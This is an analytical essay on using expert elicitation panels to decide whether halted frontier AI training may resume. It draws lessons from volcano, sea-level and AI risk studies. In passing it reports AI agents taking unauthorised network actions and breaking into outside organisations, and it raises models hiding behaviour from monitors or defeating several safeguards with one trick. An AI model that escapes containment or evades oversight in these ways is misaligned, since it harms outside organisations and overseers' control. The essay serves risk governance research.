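A restart panel could start forecasting before anything has gone wrong, as GNS does whenever a volcano is restless. Every quarter, it might estimate how many times the monitors will catch a model using an unapproved connection, then check its estimate against the logs. After two years, officials would have a record of the panel's accuracy to consult during a halt. If the members and questions stayed much the same, a higher estimate would more likely reflect a change in the risk than a change of panel. The company should publish the estimates and the outcomes. GNS did not routinely publish its elicited probabilities, so outsiders could not score its longer record.

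The experts on Montserrat built a good forecasting record by watching one volcano through five phases of lava extrusion. AI models change more between training runs than the volcano did between phases, and a panel that had accurately forecast accidental escapes might do badly with a model that had learned to hide its behavior from its monitors.

A restart panel would also need a limit on acceptable risk. GNS could base its limit on existing guidance about deaths at work, but there is no comparable guidance for unauthorised actions by an AI model. GNS's staff can also see the risk estimate and refuse to go, whereas the organisations that OpenAI's agents reached in 2026 had no such choice. A limit acceptable for people who knowingly take a risk may therefore be too lenient for those organisations.

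## Climate risk: estimates that cannot be checked for decades

Officials on Montserrat could check a forecast within a year, but a planner has to design a flood barrier long before anyone can check an estimate of how far the sea will rise by 2100. Climate scientists have used elicitation for such questions since the 1990s, and they disagree about whether to combine the experts' answers.

### Showing each scientist separately

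Morgan and Keith (1995), in *Subjective judgements by climate experts*, interviewed climate scientists about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. They displayed each scientist's answer separately instead of pooling the answers. Morgan's general objection to pooling is that it hides disagreements between theories.

Suppose an interviewer asks two scientists how likely it is that a doubling of atmospheric CO2 will cause more than 3°C of warming. If both answer 50%, neither knows, and better data might help them both. If one answers 5% and the other 95%, each is nearly certain and at least one has the wrong theory. The equally weighted average is 50% in both cases, although the second case calls for an argument between the scientists.

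Separate interviews can also reveal agreement. For *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010), Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 leading climate scientists, all of whom ranked the response of clouds to warming as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperatures. A research funder can use that finding to decide where to spend money, which fits Morgan's warning in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science. Similarly, a restart panel that agreed only on which test would most reduce its uncertainty would still give the company useful information.

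But a planner needs a single height for a barrier, and 14 separate distributions don't provide one. The ice sheet studies pooled the experts' answers instead.

### The 2013 ice-sheet panel

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are the most uncertain part of sea-level forecasts, because scientists only partly understand how ice flows into a warming ocean. In 2013 the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall, who also worked on the Montserrat assessments, published a study that applied Cooke's classical model to the ice sheets. De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, report that 13 of the 26 experts approached took part. The validation data that Cooke and colleagues published list ten experts and 11 calibration questions for this study, so apparently not all 13 were scored.

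One calibration question was how much ice Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost per square metre in 2009/2010. This kind of question is arguably a last resort in Hanea and Nane's ranking, because the answer already existed and Iceland's glaciers are very different from an Antarctic ice sheet.

The experts estimated how fast each ice sheet would be raising the sea in 2100. These are the performance-weighted answers, in millimetres a year:

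| Ice sheet | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 0.66 | 2.44 | 5.97 |
| West Antarctica | 0.19 | 1.56 | 16.94 |
| East Antarctica | −0.84 | 0.22 | 7.58 |

Greenland has the highest 50% value but the lowest 95% value, so someone who looked only at the middle estimates would worry most about the ice sheet with the smallest high-end estimate.

Planners needed the total rise over the century, which nobody had asked the experts to estimate. To calculate it, Bamber and Aspinall had to choose the shape of each distribution, how strongly the ice sheets' contributions were correlated, and how the rate would change between 2010 and 2100. They assumed that the rate would increase steadily from 0.9 mm a year. If it reached 5.5 mm a year, for example, it would average 3.2 mm a year and add 29 cm in 90 years. Their pooled distribution for the total rise had a median of 29 cm and a 95th percentile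 of 84 cm.

### Other totals from the same answers

De Vries and van de Wal reanalysed the 2013 answers and showed how much the 84 cm depended on the analysts' choices. Bamber and Aspinall had fitted log-normal curves, which have a long upper tail and a lowest possible value. The experts had not given that lowest value, and moving it changes the top of the curve far more than the bottom. The 95% value for the total rise was 117 cm when de Vries and van de Wal chose the lowest value so that the curve passed exactly through all three quantiles, and 70 cm when they set it at −3 mm a year for all three ice sheets.

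They could not tell which value Bamber and Aspinall had used and had to read some of the experts' answers off a graph by eye. Bamber and Aspinall had published enough detail for outsiders to challenge the study, but not enough to reproduce it exactly.

They also objected to the weights, because the high values for Antarctica came largely from a few experts with very high estimates who happened to have earned high weights. Their alternative weighted all the experts equally. For each quantile, they fitted a curve to the spread of the experts' answers, drew values at random from the curves, calculated the total rise, and repeated this 10,000 times. The median result for the 95th percentile was 53 cm, and half of the results lay between 38 and 77 cm.

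Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on “How to interpret expert judgment assessments”*. They corrected the critics' mistaken belief that the weights reflected the experts' ratings of their own expertise. The analysts had collected those ratings but not used them. They argued that the critics' method was only an unusual way of averaging quantiles, which tends to produce ranges that are too narrow. On the log-normal curves, they explained that their software had not required them to choose a lowest value. This doesn't explain the gap between 84 and 117 cm, and they acknowledged that other fits were possible.

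The reply seems to misdescribe the critics' method, because a curve fitted to the spread of the answers preserves the disagreement that an average would remove. But its warning still applies to the 53 cm figure, which is roughly the median expert's 95% value, so about half the panel would put the chance of exceeding it above 5%. A planner who wants a level that the panel as a whole gives a 5% chance of exceeding needs a higher figure. The 53 cm and 84 cm figures measure different things, and neither paper says so plainly.

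De Vries and van de Wal's most practical advice is to ask experts for the quantity the decision needs. They found a 2014 survey by Benjamin Horton and three colleagues, which asked directly about total sea-level rise, easier to reanalyse.

### The 2018 panel

Bamber and Aspinall repeated the exercise with Cooke and two others. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), they held two-day workshops in Washington and near London with 22 experts. Nine other experts had declined or could not attend. The analysts later removed one expert from each workshop for misreading a definition or a baseline, and gave the reasons in the supplement.

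The experts considered two futures, in which warming levels off in 2100 at 2°C or at 5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Fixing the temperature meant that glaciologists did not also have to estimate how much the planet would warm. In each future, they estimated snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea for each of the three ice sheets at four dates. They gave three quantiles for each of these 72 quantities. The table gives the pooled results for the three ice sheets combined, in centimetres since 2000.

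| Year | 2°C: median | 2°C: 95% value | 5°C: median | 5°C: 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 | 27 | 12 | 38 |
| 2100 | 26 | 81 | 51 | 178 |
| 2200 | 72 | 231 | 130 | 750 |
| 2300 | 120 | 426 | 225 | 988 |

Including the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of other glaciers, the 95% value for sea-level rise by 2100 at 5°C exceeds 2 m. Greenland is the largest contributor to the average rise in that scenario, supplying about half, but it supplies less than a third in the worst tenth of outcomes, where West Antarctica contributes the most.

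The analysts also asked how the extremes were connected. Typically, they asked for the probability that melting would exceed its 95% value if the flow of ice exceeded its own. If the two were independent, the answer would be 5%. For 2300 at 5°C, the three ice sheets' 95% values add up to 1,208 cm, but that sum is the right 95% value for the total only if all three always reach their extremes together. The pooled 95% value was 823 cm assuming independence and 966 cm with the connections the experts described. These three figures leave out the ice loss already under way in 2000–2010. A restart panel could ask the same kind of question about two safeguards, since a model that gets past one may be more likely to get past the other.

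The experts answered these questions only for 2100 at 5°C, and the analysts applied their answers to every other date and to the cooler scenario. The calibration questions did not test how well the experts judged such connections.

### How much the weights mattered

The 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. In the supplement, Bamber and colleagues list calibration scores from 0.52 down to about one in 70 million. The usual optimisation would have kept only two experts. The analysts wanted wider representation, so they set the cut-off at 0.01, which kept eight. Even then, the two best scorers together had 58% of the weight.

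The supplement contains enough data to compare four ways of pooling the experts' estimates. The figures below are mean sea-level rises by 2100 at 5°C of warming, again without the continuing ice loss, which would add about 8 cm. Comparing means is fair because dependence between the ice sheets changes the spread of the total but not its mean.

| Weighting | Experts with any weight | Mean rise (cm) |
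|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 86 |
| Equal | 8 | 63 |
| Performance | 8 | 59 |
| Optimised performance | 2 | 56 |

Excluding 12 experts lowered the mean by 23 cm. Weighting the remaining 8 by their scores lowered it by only 4 cm more. The choice of cut-off therefore matters much more than the exact weights given to the experts above it.

The excluded experts were, on the whole, more worried than those who kept their weight. Weighting lowered the mean in 2018, whereas in 2013, according to de Vries and van de Wal, it had raised the upper estimates. Nobody could have known which way the weights would shift the estimates before scoring the experts.

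The optimised weights were also unstable. Cooke and colleagues tested them by recalculating the weights on every possible set of 13 of the 16 questions, 560 in all. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these trials. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero (the expert was ignored) to one (only that expert counted), depending on which three questions were left out.

This is unsurprising for such a short test. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) mentions a rule of thumb that such a test needs at least five expected results in each range, often relaxed to one. Since only 5% of true values should fall below an expert's 5% value, the strict rule would require 100 questions and the relaxed one 20. The published estimate is probably steadier than the trials suggest, because its lower cut-off spreads the weight over more people. When the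 analysts removed experts or questions one at a time, the pooled distribution changed little compared with how much the experts differed from one another.

The two workshops also provide a test of repeatability. When each group's weights were optimised separately, the American experts' median for 2100 at 5°C was 48 cm and the Europeans' was 42 cm. Their 95% values, which matter most for safety, were further apart, at 157 and 198 cm respectively. This is a weaker test than two independent studies would be, because the same team ran both workshops with the same questions.

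The pooled figures, including the 178 cm estimate, do not show that the panel disagreed about why the West Antarctic ice sheet was changing. The analysts asked all 22 participants whether recent changes in the ice sheets were due mainly to natural variability or to outside causes such as human-made warming, and let them split their vote. For Greenland, outside causes got 19.2 of the 22 votes. For West Antarctica, the ice sheet behind the worst outcomes, the panel split almost evenly, with 11.2 votes for natural variability and 10.8 for outside causes.

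### A separate category at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, used these results without endorsing them as probabilities. Its sixth assessment, published in 2021, based its main sea-level projections on processes that the panel judged it could project with at least medium confidence. For very high emissions, they gave a likely rise of 63–101 cm by 2100, where "likely" means a chance of at least 66%.

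The IPCC used the 2019 elicitation in a second set of projections, along with a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. It gave this set low confidence. It warned that it could not rule out sea-level rise approaching 2 m by 2100 under very high emissions, because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets.

The IPCC's system grades the basis for an estimate separately from the estimate. A scientist with decades of measurements and another with only a hunch may both write down 5%. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, by Millner, Calel and colleagues, examines whether a single probability can represent what climate experts know. The IPCC's low-confidence label is one practical response to that doubt. A restart panel could attach a similar grade to its pooled figure. The decision rule would then have to specify what happens when the estimated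 risk is below the limit but confidence is low, because otherwise officials would decide that afterwards.

### What later models can and cannot check

Observations will not test the 2100 estimates soon. Even in 2050, the medians for 2°C and 5°C of warming differ by only 2 cm, and most of the upper tail appears after that date.

Expert estimates can be compared with models before observations can check them. Bamber and colleagues compared their panel's Antarctic estimates with a statistical approximation of an ice-sheet model, published by Tamsin Edwards and colleagues in 2019. The model gave lower values than the panel when it left out collapsing ice cliffs, but its median and 95% value were well above the panel's when it included them. The panel may have weighed the two possibilities sensibly, but falling between them does not confirm its estimates, because the right answer could turn out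 to be close to either version of the model.

*Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses*, a 2017 study, fitted a model to earlier expert assessments and then added geological and instrumental records. In one version of the analysis, adding the records changed the 90% range for Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 from 14–55 cm to 15–55 cm. The records were consistent with the experts' answers but barely narrowed the range.

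More research has sometimes widened the range of expert estimates. The 2018 panel gave a larger range than the 2013 panel even for less warming, possibly because scientists had by then proposed new ways ice could be lost quickly. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* describes this divergence as "negative learning" and cautions that the conditions for good elicitation are hard to meet when nobody has observed the process. The earlier range was probably too narrow, although no observation had contradicted it.

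Bamber and colleagues recommend that planners consider a sea-level rise of more than 2 m this century. Planners can follow that advice without believing that the chance is exactly 5%, because it is enough that many informed scientists take the possibility seriously. A restart rule that compares a pooled probability with a limit needs a more precise estimate. In the 2018 study, the choice of weights alone could raise the mean by about half, from 56 to 86 cm. A similar increase would move an estimated 4% chance of catastrophe above a 5% limit.

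## What expert panels on AI risk have done so far

Researchers have only recently begun to use structured elicitation for AI risk. Their panels have estimated how much AI helps cybercriminals and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2030. These questions are related to whether halted training may resume, but none concerns a single training run with a listed set of safeguards.

### From benchmark scores to the chance of an attack

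AI companies measure their models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A high score on a hacking benchmark suggests that a model could help a criminal, but not how much. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which cybersecurity experts tried to estimate how much.

The experts considered a criminal group that has used deceptive emails to get into a large American company's systems and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of creating it without AI at 25%. The experts estimated the chance if the group could use a language model, given the hardest puzzle the model could solve on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. They did this for five puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and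 a half hours to solve.

The online workshop lasted two hours and followed the IDEA protocol, in which experts make private estimates before and after a discussion. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes for each puzzle, including five for discussion. The table shows each group's average final estimate for four of the puzzles, calculated from the published answers.

| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
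|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |

The groups agreed about a weak model but disagreed about a strong one. Group A thought a model that could solve hard puzzles would greatly help the many criminal groups that have little technical skill. Group B thought that creating real malware involves many connected problems, while a puzzle is isolated, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

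Discussion generally reduced disagreement within each group, but it did not reliably reduce disagreement between the two groups. The gap between the groups' averages shrank on the three easier puzzles in the table, for example from 16 to 14 percentage points on the 42-minute puzzle, but grew from 18 to 25 points on the four-hour puzzle. On the four-hour puzzle, Group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before the discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. Group B's two estimates were 32% and 35% before, and both were 33% after.

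If a company had convened only one of these groups, it would have seen close agreement and had no reason to suspect that another group would agree on a very different number. Splitting a restart panel in two would take little effort and could reveal such a difference. Averaging all five final estimates gives 48%, although nobody gave an answer between 33% and 55%. Morgan objects to pooling answers from rival theories for this reason.

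The panel was also very small. Of the 20 experts invited, nine attended, and two left after an hour. Murray and colleagues excluded another two who had misread the question. This left three people in Group A and two in Group B for the harder puzzles, so the disagreement may reflect the views of a few individuals rather than two schools of thought.

The question was not precise enough. During the workshop, experts asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or had done so once. Some also felt drawn to raise their estimate for each new puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. The time humans took to solve a puzzle was also an imperfect guide to its difficulty. One member of Group A thought the two-hour puzzle was more tedious than the 42-minute one but needed less creativity, and gave it a lower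 estimate.

Overall, the experts thought that the models of the time raised the criminals' chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. The models of the time included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the lower estimate is out of date. The higher one could still apply to a newer model, but once several models can solve every puzzle, Cybench can no longer show which of them is most dangerous.

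### Combining many estimates into one risk

Creating malware is only one step in an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to estimate the total damage from attacks. It breaks the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The researchers first use statistics and past incidents to estimate these quantities for attacks made without AI, and an expert reviews their estimates. A panel then estimates how the quantities would change at about five levels of AI capability.

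Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $3 million. The expected yearly damage is

50 × 4 × 0.02 × $3 million = $12 million.

If AI increases the number of groups to 60, the attempts per group to six and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $32.4 million. None of the three quantities grows by more than half, but the expected damage nearly triples. A panel asked only about the success rate would miss most of this increase.

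The method fixes some of the pilot's problems. "The hardest task a model can solve" now means the hardest task it solves more than 90% of the time. Experts answer the IDEA protocol's four-step question for each quantity. Forecasters with strong records question the experts' reasoning during the discussion, because malware experts may have little practice with probabilities.

To combine the answers, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so the method gives them equal weight and in effect averages their distributions rather than their quantiles. All the values in one calculation come from the same person because someone who expects AI to help with one step of an attack probably expects it to help with the others. Mixing high answers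 from some experts with low answers from others would make the extremes partly cancel out.

Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad inputs. They took 12 probabilities with written reasons, falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons, and gave the full set to one cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. A restart panel could use this test to check that a reviewer is paying attention, but Murray and colleagues tried it on only one person. It also shows only that he could recognise numbers altered on purpose, which may be easier to spot than an honest mistake that most of the field shares.

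One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so a company would need to build the model before a halt and then ask the panel to update only the estimates that the incident had changed.

The method also fits criminal misuse better than the incidents behind OpenAI's halts. Murray and colleagues choose scenarios partly by how common they have been, and concede that this could miss new ones, such as an AI agent attacking on its own. They argue that such scenarios are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face seven months after the paper appeared. The comparison with a world without AI also fails for this kind of incident, because that world has no model that could escape from its developer. The method captures experts' uncertainty about average damage but probably understates the risk from rare, enormous losses,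 which its designers recommend modelling separately.

Steve Barrett and co-authors applied the method to cyberattacks in a companion study. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which reused the study's ransomware panel, reports that the experts estimated ten quantities, including the number of attackers and the size of the ransom. One measure of the spread among the human experts fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second, so most of their disagreement remained. The numbers of attackers and attempts were among the hardest quantities to estimate. This is a problem because the expected damage is proportional to each of them and, unlike a probability, a count has no upper limit.

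### Probabilities for the claims of a safety case

OpenAI's September safety case included no probability for its assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. Barrett and another group of co-authors have proposed filling such gaps by using a Delphi process to assign a probability to each basic claim in a safety case. The developer could then calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

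If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true and the panel gives each a 95% probability, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For the whole argument to reach 95%, each claim would need about 99.5%. Few experts can tell those two levels of confidence apart from experience, because they would need to have judged hundreds of similar claims to learn how often they were wrong.

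The claims are also unlikely to be independent, so multiplying their probabilities can make the argument look weaker or stronger than it is. If one flaw in the network would make all ten claims false together, the probability that they are all true could be as high as 95%, which is well above the result of multiplying. Making the argument look too strong is the more dangerous error, and it happens when backup safeguards share a weakness, as when one maintenance mistake disables two reactor pumps. If a network filter and a monitor each have a 5% chance of failing, multiplying gives a 0.25% chance that both fail, but the chance could be 5% if the same trick defeats both. Murray and colleagues note that simple methods for combining the claims often rely on independence assumptions that are hard to defend.

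A panel's confidence in a safety argument is different from the probability that the system is safe. The claim that a monitor catches every escape attempt is false if the monitor would miss one in a thousand, but a model may never make an attempt that the monitor would miss. So a panel that is 60% confident in the argument has not estimated a 40% chance of an escape. An official who wants an estimate of that chance has to ask the panel for it directly.

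According to Murray and colleagues, the probabilities in the proposal came from language models, which the researchers told to answer as 50 different kinds of expert, such as a macroeconomist. The value of these probabilities for deciding on a restart depends on whether simulated experts can stand in for real ones.

### 272 experts on 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues convened the largest panel so far, 272 experts from 37 countries, for a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI pursuing goals of its own. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. An expert could, for example, give "severe" 30% and "catastrophic" 10%.

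They did this for two futures. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
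|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks averaged at least 10%. With mitigations, five still averaged more than 10%, and all 24 averaged at least 5%.

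These figures rest on a broad definition of "catastrophic", which covered any of the following outcomes: more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Treating the first two as equal values a death at $100,000, far less than regulators in rich countries usually assume. A reader who sees "21.5% chance of catastrophe" may think of mass deaths when many of the experts were thinking of financial losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

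The financial scale also had a gap. "Severe" losses ended at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones began at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fit no category. The researchers had raised the upper threshold after a trial with six experts because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. A restart panel should test its definitions in the same way, then check that they cover every possible outcome.

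As in the earthquake studies, a few very worried experts can pull the average up, and Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The estimates for the 18 risks also don't give an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap and the researchers did not ask for a joint probability. For example, an AI that helps to design a biological weapon fits both of the first two rows. Treating the risks as independent would ignore this overlap, and would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if each risk had exactly a 10% chance.

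Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Headlines can easily lose this distinction. For example, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary page, states in a heading that 18 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

The sample may also have biased the ratings upwards. Of 826 experts whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 (20%) took part, and others volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a survey about its risks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. This makes sense for technical knowledge, but people may choose to work on a risk because they think it is serious.

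In all, 214 experts (79%) completed the three rounds. The main paper does not report how far their opinions moved between rounds, although the data are public. This omission is important in a Delphi study because Dalkey's experiments found that feedback narrows the range of answers much more than it improves them. The survey also pre-filled each expert's previous answers, which saved time but makes it hard to tell whether an expert reconsidered an unchanged answer or just clicked "next".

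The study used a strict definition of consensus for its questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. At least 90% of the ratings had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale. A minimum share of experts also had to choose the median itself, but this share is over 60% in one part of the paper and over 50% in another. This inconsistency is minor in a survey, but if the rule were used to decide whether training may resume, the two versions could lead to opposite decisions.

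This study comes closest to a resumption judgment in its estimate for pragmatic mitigations, which is the risk that remains once people have taken precautions. But the researchers deliberately left the mitigations vague, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert who answered 12% may have assumed strict laws, while another who gave the same answer may have assumed a few voluntary tests. A panel deciding whether training may resume would have to judge one written list of safeguards.

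### Panels made of language models

Because a human Delphi study takes months and a language model can answer in minutes, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts and the facilitator with language models. Each simulated expert receives a role, such as a malware analyst or a security compliance officer, and gives an estimate with reasons. Another model summarises the answers without names, and the simulated experts then revise their estimates.

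Lorenz and Fritz report correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 between their panels' estimates and the published success rates of AI agents (models equipped to carry out tasks on a computer) on three cybersecurity benchmarks. For Cybench, one of these benchmarks, they hid the score of each of 20 agents in turn, showed the panel the other 19 scores with the agents' names, and asked it to estimate the missing one.

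A high correlation means that the panel gave higher estimates to the agents with higher scores, but the estimates could still be far off. If three agents scored 10%, 20% and 30% and a panel guessed 40%, 50% and 60%, the correlation would be perfect and every guess would be 30 points too high. The simulated panels avoided this problem. The two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 points, while guessing the average score of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

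The panels could do this task well, but it only required them to estimate one missing score after seeing the others. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on another benchmark, CyberGym. Most of the accuracy returned when they revealed the agents' names, while a description of the benchmark alone hardly helped. The panels evidently knew which AI models were stronger and where a missing score would fit among the rest. A panel deciding whether halted training may resume would have no comparable list of past restarts and their outcomes to work from.

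The benchmark test also left out Delphi's feedback rounds. Each panel answered once, and the researchers averaged the answers. The correlations therefore don't show whether later rounds make simulated experts more accurate.

Two further results are discouraging for restart decisions. On CyberGym, errors were largest when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A company training its most capable model yet is always in that position. The ranges that the simulated experts considered plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A decision rule based on a 95% value would need ranges that contain the true score much more often.

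Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones. On the malware questions from the 2025 pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group. GPT-5.1's agreement with Group A doesn't show that its estimates were accurate, because Group B may have been right instead.

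The researchers also compared the simulated panels with the ice-sheet experts of 2018. For 2050 with high warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 mm of sea-level rise from the ice sheets, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, one simulated panel's median was 2.6 times the other's. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 observations made after 2018, its medians fell by 11–28%. Being able to rerun an assessment so easily is an advantage, but nobody can yet tell whether the new medians are closer to the truth.

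A panel of five simulated experts is also less diverse if they all run on one model. On the ransomware questions, simulated experts with different roles but the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round and only 0.5 after feedback. Experts with the same role but different models differed by 4.8 points, and feedback barely changed this. Giving one model five roles therefore produces similar opinions, and an organiser who wants a range of opinions should use several models. The close agreement after feedback would also be a poor measure of uncertainty.

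A company could use panels simulated by language models to find ambiguous questions before it takes up the time of real experts, even if the simulated estimates are inaccurate. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts' estimates of the ransom were far below the human ones. The question was about the amount paid when a victim did pay, which the briefing put at $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had instead started from $165,000, the average over all victims, 30% of whom paid. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimate came within 6% of the human median.

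The researchers found the ambiguity because the answers disagreed with the human panel's. If they had checked and clarified only the questions where the answers disagreed, agreement would have risen even if other questions were just as ambiguous. When the decision is whether to resume training, somebody should settle the wording of the questions before seeing any answers that count.

Lorenz and Fritz fairly call their evidence "partial validation". It supports using simulated panels to fill in a large risk model with rough estimates, but not to decide whether halted training may resume. In that decision, the danger may be a behaviour that no earlier model has shown and that is therefore absent from the training data. A panel of language models might also share the blind spots of the model it is judging, particularly if the same company built both.

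### How accurate AI experts have been

Scoring experts on questions with known answers would be the natural way to choose between Group A and Group B, or between human and simulated experts. Neither the malware pilot nor the 272-person Delphi did this. The risk-modelling method includes "simple calibration exercises", but only as practice, and it then weights the experts equally. Lorenz and Fritz scored their language models against known results but did not score any people. None of these studies used Cooke's calibration score to weight human experts on AI risk.

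Saeri and colleagues concede that their experts specialize in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters. They also cite research in which such specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, often without expertise in the subject.

The best-known comparison of AI experts and superforecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3%, while the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. The participants exchanged arguments for months and still did not agree. Nobody can score those estimates, but the participants also made forecasts for the next few years, which the institute checked in a 2025 follow-up.

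The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. Across all the near-term questions, which also covered other subjects, neither group was clearly more accurate. The more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about long-term risk.

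This limits how useful calibration questions could be for a restart panel. They could still identify members whose ranges are far too narrow. But if near-term accuracy is unrelated to views about severe risk, performance weights could raise or lower the panel's estimate of that risk depending on who happened to score well, as they seem to have done for the two ice-sheet panels. Near-term accuracy might be more closely related to answers about the next 90 days than to answers about 2100, but nobody has tested this for AI.

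Since the tournament, the institute's standing panel of AI experts has also underestimated AI performance. The panel forecast a score of 14% on one hard coding benchmark, and the result was 33%. A single miss is weak evidence, but it is in the same direction as the tournament forecasters' errors. Experts who underestimate a model's capabilities may also underestimate its chance of getting past a safeguard.

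But they may not be as wrong about harm. Group B's members would say that a jump in a benchmark score need not mean a similar jump in what a model can do in the world, and safeguards can improve too. A panel could avoid part of the problem by waiting until the company has tested the model, so that it only has to guess the consequences of the model's abilities. This works better for a release than for a training run, because a model in training will keep gaining abilities after the panel has answered.

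## How an auditable determination on AI safety readiness could be run

The procedure below illustrates how a panel could estimate the risk of one training run with a written list of safeguards. It combines steps used in other fields, but nobody has tried the combination. The developer and its numbers are invented, while the agreements and disputes from 2026 are real.

Suppose the developer halted training after a model opened a network connection it had no permission to use. The developer has since closed the security gap and wants to train the model for another 60 days. A regulator, not the panel, has set the risk limit. Training may resume if the panel's pooled probability of a serious containment failure is below 3%.

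### A safety case as the evidence file

Everyone on the panel needs the same evidence, and a safety case is a sensible way to organise it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express's summary, its guidelines include storing unalterable transcripts of what AI agents did and tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress.

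A safety case argues for a conclusion, so its writers may leave out whatever weakens the argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most safety cases proposed for AI argue that a finished model is safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it. They point out that aerospace engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the planes didn't crash in tests. They also warn against "paper safety", in which a document rubber-stamps a decision.

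The evidence file should therefore include test results and a history of which behaviour the training rewarded, how staff handled earlier alerts, and which safeguards have failed. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into rigid standards. An elicitation is compatible with this objection because only the target question and the limit are fixed, and the developer may argue in whatever way suits its safeguards.

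Outside evaluators would add the case against resuming training. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to verify or falsify each safety claim a developer makes. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo is testing the claim, among others, that training did not give models an incentive to undermine the controls on them. The panel could read each claim alongside the evaluators' finding.

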